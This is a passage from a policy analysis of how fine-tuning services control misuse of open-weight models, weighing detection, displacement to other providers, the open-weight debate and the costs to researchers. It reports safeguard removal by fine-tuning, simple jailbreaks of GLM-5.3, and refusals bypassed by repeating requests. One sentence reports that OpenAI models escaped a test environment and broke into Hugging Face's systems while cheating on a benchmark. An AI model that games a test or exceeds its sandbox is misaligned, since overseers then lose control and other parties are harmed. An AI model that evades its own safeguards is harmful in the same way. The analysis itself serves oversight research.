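So the provider would have a 41% chance of seeing no misuse at all, along with about 20 false alarms. With 10,000 jobs, the chance of catching no misuse would fall to about one in 8,000. Even then, the provider might miss careful attackers, who would know from the announcement that the weights were coming within days and would wait for a copy that nobody could monitor.

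Four days is also too short for most of the defensive work that the policy describes. An organisation that learns of a flaw on Thursday has to write, test and install a fix, and few could do that by Monday. A worst-case fine-tuning study on the scale of OpenAI's wouldn't fit either. The main reinforcement learning run for Inkling 2 Small took nine days by itself.

The model got some scrutiny before November 5. Thinking Machines had tried early checkpoints on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha, to see how the model handled real programming work. The outside testers may also have started before the launch, as they did with Inkling. But the company tied the release to the completion of their tests and didn't announce what result would have stopped it. It also named the release week in advance, which suggests that it expected the model to pass.

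The model's capabilities were a reason to take longer over the release. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on an index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, which would make it the strongest open-weight model from outside China once the weights were public. Its score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of agent work, rose from 5% to 46%. Because these gains are so large, safety results for the older models are weak evidence about the new one. But the company usually judges a release by what it adds to the models already available, and several Chinese open-weight models were about as capable or better, so it may have seen no point in waiting a few more weeks.

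A hosted stage suits some models better than others. On November 20, Hugging Face introduced Inkling 2 Mini as a model to run on people's own computers. Tests on Tinker could still show how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, but not how people use it at home.

### GLM-5.3 and its licence

The Chinese company Z.ai also offered hosted access first for GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model. In August 2026 the model was available through Z.ai's subscription for programmers, and the company planned to publish the weights soon afterwards, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Z.ai says the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, many of them of medium or high severity. A hosted period gives maintainers some time to fix such flaws before anyone can download the model and search for them.

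The weights are now public. The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence, "glm-5.3", which reportedly requires very large hosting companies to go through a security review. The Apache 2.0 licence that Thinking Machines chose for Inkling 2 Small lets anyone host the model without such a review.

A condition on hosts is easier to enforce than a ban on harmful modifications, because a large hosting company is visible and has a business to lose. Its effect on harmful fine-tuning would depend on what the review examines. A review that checked only whether outsiders could break into the servers would do nothing about a paying customer who trains a model by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, but one that covered misuse monitoring could give large providers a common standard. Small providers would presumably fall below the size limit, as would anyone who trains the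 model on a few rented servers.

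## What service controls achieve when the weights are public

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 may bind the large companies that host the model, but anyone can download the weights and train them privately. This also limits every control a provider might adopt. If Thinking Machines Lab refuses to remove a Qwen model's safeguards, the customer can download the model for free and train it on a rented GPU, so the refusal seems to achieve nothing.

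The usual reply is that many would-be misusers lack the skill, time or hardware to train a model themselves. How much a refusal helps therefore depends on how common such people are and how many misusers go to a careful provider.

### The share of misuse prevented

A simple formula combines the objection and the reply:

$$\text{share of misuse prevented} = s \times b \times (1 - d)$$

Here $s$ is the share of attempted misuse that goes through services with controls, $b$ is the share of those attempts that the controls block, and $d$ is displacement, the share of blocked misuse that succeeds by another route. With illustrative values of 40%, 70% and 60%, the result is

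$$0.40 \times 0.70 \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.112$$

or about 11%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 400 would go through controlled services, which would block 280. Of those 280, 168 would succeed elsewhere and 112 would not.

Because the three factors multiply, a better detector at one provider has limited value. Even perfect detection would raise the result only from 11% to 16%. Controls that blocked half of the attempts would also reach 16% if they covered 80% of misuse instead of 40%. They would probably do better in practice, because refused customers would have fewer providers without controls to turn to.

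If a model is available only through its developer's service, everyone who wants to fine-tune it has to use that service, so $s$ is 100% unless someone steals the weights. Refused customers can't train that model elsewhere, though some will get what they want from an open-weight model instead. If 20% of them do, and the developer blocks the same 70%, the controls prevent 56% of misuse.

| Model | Through controlled services | Blocked | Displacement | Prevented |
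|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 40% | 70% | 60% | 11% |
| Closed, with poor open substitutes | 100% | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Closed, with good open substitutes | 100% | 70% | 60% | 28% |

So strong open-weight models also weaken the controls on closed ones.

Nobody has measured any of these values for real customers. The blocking rate has the most evidence, since Egler and colleagues' agent caught 56% of attack audits with 1% false alarms, but the researchers chose those attacks. Estimating the share of misuse that goes through controlled services would require counting misuse on other services and on home computers, which nobody monitors. Measuring displacement would require following people after a service refuses them. Providers could learn a little by checking whether banned customers reappear at other companies, but they would miss everyone who switched to their own GPUs. The controls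 would prevent 22% of misuse if displacement were 20% instead of 60%, and less than 3% if it were 90%.

Distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's, raises a similar problem. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic says they cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, because patchy protection would move the copying to less protected services. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, so they are evidence about blocking but don't measure how much copying moved elsewhere.

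### Skilled and unskilled misusers

The formula counts every attempt equally, although a skilled attacker can do far more damage than a careless one. Skilled attackers are also less likely to use a monitored service, better at avoiding detection and more able to train a model themselves. The same 1,000 attempts might divide like this:

| | Attempts | Through controlled services | Blocked | Succeed elsewhere | Prevented |
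|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 800 | 360 | 270 | 159 | 111 |
| Skilled | 200 | 40 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 280 | 168 | 112 |

If a skilled attempt does 20 times as much harm as an unskilled one, the attempts would together cause 4,800 units of harm (800 + 200 × 20). The controls would prevent 131 of those units (111 + 20), or 2.7%. On these guesses, provider controls would prevent some fraud and harassment by people with little technical knowledge but do almost nothing to stop a well-funded weapons project.

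The formula also leaves out some benefits. If a misuser needs three extra weeks to train a model, software maintainers have that much longer to fix flaws. Identity checks may also help later investigations or deter some people from trying.

Displacement also depends on what the customer wants. Someone who only wants a model that complies may not need to train anything. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post on Anthropic's findings, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200. Displacement is probably close to 100% for this kind of customer, and it should be lower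 for someone who wants to add a new skill.

### The open-weight debate

Stricter rules on publishing weights would reduce displacement, at least for future models. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction the companies that make such models.

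Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure and leave critical technology with a handful of companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Google and OpenAI also signed, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

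The signatories accept that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail too. That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

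Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main argument against stopping American businesses from using Chinese models is that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. That argument is much weaker against controls on hosted fine-tuning, because the customers include anonymous people with $20 to spend.

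Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who gains from wider access. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense could take years. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. Testing before release can keep a dangerous model from becoming public, and that would reduce displacement far more than anything a fine-tuning provider could do after release.

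Thinking Machines Lab supports open weights for a different reason. It argues that the people doing a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape the model. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders inspect and revise the assumptions a developer has built in. The company accepts that release is irreversible. When it assessed Inkling, it considered whether easy customisation could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. This is a useful admission from a company that sells easy customisation, because if convenience matters to misusers, removing it should stop some of them.

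Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is concern about concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Open models also have more practical benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a company can run an open-weight model without sending data back to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw the model once the company depends on it. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires direct access to the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets these benefits against permanently losing the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

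Money influences these positions. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and in September it bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, say extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

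There is still little evidence of serious harm. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims seldom find out which model an attacker used.

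Service controls are a compromise between these positions. They don't ban any model, so they preserve most of the benefits of open weights, but customers can still download the model and leave the service. The controls reduce privacy more than any other benefit, though a hospital that doesn't want a provider examining its training can train the model itself if it has the staff.

### What the US government has done

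In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The report came out of Biden's 2023 order on AI and predates open-weight models that can build working cyberattacks, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

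The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. In early August 2026 it covered only closed-source models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to add powerful open-weight models. It is hard to establish whether they were added, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

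The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models in general. Zhou found in mid-October that it had not put their developers on the Entity List, a step that would restrict American companies' dealings with them. Congress was considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would place the same restrictions on the Pentagon for models from ten named companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

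The defence bill also covers models substantially derived from restricted ones through fine-tuning. If it becomes law, a defence contractor couldn't supply the Pentagon with a Kimi model that it had fine-tuned on Tinker, even for translating maintenance manuals. The contractor might switch to GPT-OSS or Inkling. The bill wouldn't stop a criminal from fine-tuning Kimi, because criminals don't sell to the Pentagon. Neither bill, as Zhou describes them, would require a fine-tuning provider to check what its customers are training.

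### Substitutes abroad

Customers refused by a fine-tuning service still have good models to choose from. AISI found that the two best open-weight models it tested, both Chinese, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found one of the two, GLM-5.2, comparable in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. However, it also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

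GLM-5.3 then came much closer to one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, Vonk reports, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising the danger of a free competitor, but CAISI published its own assessment twelve days earlier and also considered GLM-5.3 very capable.

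Price won't stop many people from using these models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused the shorter tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Ordinary developers already switch models readily. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that on a similar service from Vercel, open-weight models from all countries rose from 7% of traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Most of this use is presumably harmless, and switching takes more work for a misuser who has already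 built a training set than for a developer who changes one setting. But the figures make it hard to argue that customers refused by a service will be put off by unfamiliar models.

People can train a model outside the country where it was developed. Tinker, an American service, already offers several Chinese models and can monitor customers who train them on its servers. A company in Shenzhen could also train OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for a customer in Ohio, and neither the US nor the EU could easily inspect its records. The new American rule on remote access to chips might limit how much exported hardware such a company could use, but small training jobs need very little.

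Chinese companies have a commercial reason to offer training to foreigners. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving away model weights to sell the services around them, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. Hosted fine-tuning would fit that strategy well. A Chinese service might still know who its customers are, since Chinese law requires many online companies to register users' real names. But this might not deter an American fraudster, because American police would struggle to get the records.

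Beijing could also reduce the supply of models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. These would keep some future models off the internet but would not remove existing copies.

Some substitutes don't depend on a foreign company. SkyRL tx, an open-source program started by researchers at Berkeley, runs on the user's own hardware and accepts the same commands as Tinker. A banned customer could use the same training script with SkyRL tx on a rented server. The program doesn't supply GPUs or fix a failing server, so it helps people with some technical skill more than beginners. But one skilled person could use software like this to run a small service for many unskilled customers, accepting cryptocurrency and not screening anyone. If that happened, service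 controls would prevent fewer than the 111 unskilled attempts counted as prevented in the earlier example.

Customers of an unmonitored service would have to trust their money and prompts to an anonymous operator, who could be the police. Governments could also go after the service's bank accounts and GPU supplier, which is easier than recalling the weights from thousands of computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models at the right chokepoints.

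### The burden on researchers and small laboratories

Safety researchers are the honest customers most likely to set off a misuse detector, because some of them deliberately train models to misbehave. Suppose that out of 10,000 jobs, ten are malicious and 50 are research into removing safeguards, and that the detector can't distinguish the two and flags 90% of each. A provider that refuses every flagged job would stop nine malicious jobs and 45 experiments. If 60% of the blocked misusers succeed elsewhere, the refusals would prevent three or four cases of misuse.

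Researchers can also move elsewhere, but often less freely than criminals can. A university may not let them send data to an unknown foreign company, and they have to describe their methods when they publish. A group without its own GPUs might drop the experiment. That would also harm security, since Huang and colleagues developed Bait after attacking Tinker as ordinary customers.

Nobody seems to have measured how much research such controls have blocked. According to Zhou, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures against distillation could disrupt legitimate users, even with a reported false alarm rate below 0.1%. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists authorised security testing among the professional uses that depend on open models and warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors.

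A provider can avoid most of the damage to research by letting researchers register projects in advance, as Thinking Machines Lab in effect does with its grants. If the provider approved 40 of the 45 blocked experiments this way, the remaining harm would be fairly small. The other five would probably belong to independent researchers, students, or people in countries whose documents the provider doesn't accept. Requiring an institutional email address would be easy, but it would exclude many of them. Asking for a short description of the experiment and a named person who can vouch for the applicant would be fairer, though it would take a few hours of staff time.

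Much of the cost of controls is fixed, so small providers pay more per customer. If reviewing customers takes one employee who costs $150,000 a year, a provider with 10,000 customers pays $15 per customer, while one with 300 pays $500. Sharing screening software or a review panel with other providers would narrow the gap.

Unclear rules also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and meetings in Washington. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its testing framework. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether their models could be submitted. Being left out may help some open-source developers compete, since they face fewer obstacles, but they can't plan for a rule they haven't read. Fine-tuning providers would have the same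 difficulty planning if a government kept its standards for misuse checks secret.

Because people can train open-weight models elsewhere, a service's controls on them are weaker, but its mistakes are also less harmful. A researcher whom Tinker wrongly refuses can still download the model and find a GPU. If a developer wrongly refuses to fine-tune its closed model, the researcher has no other way to study that model, so the developer needs better evidence before it refuses and a faster appeal process.
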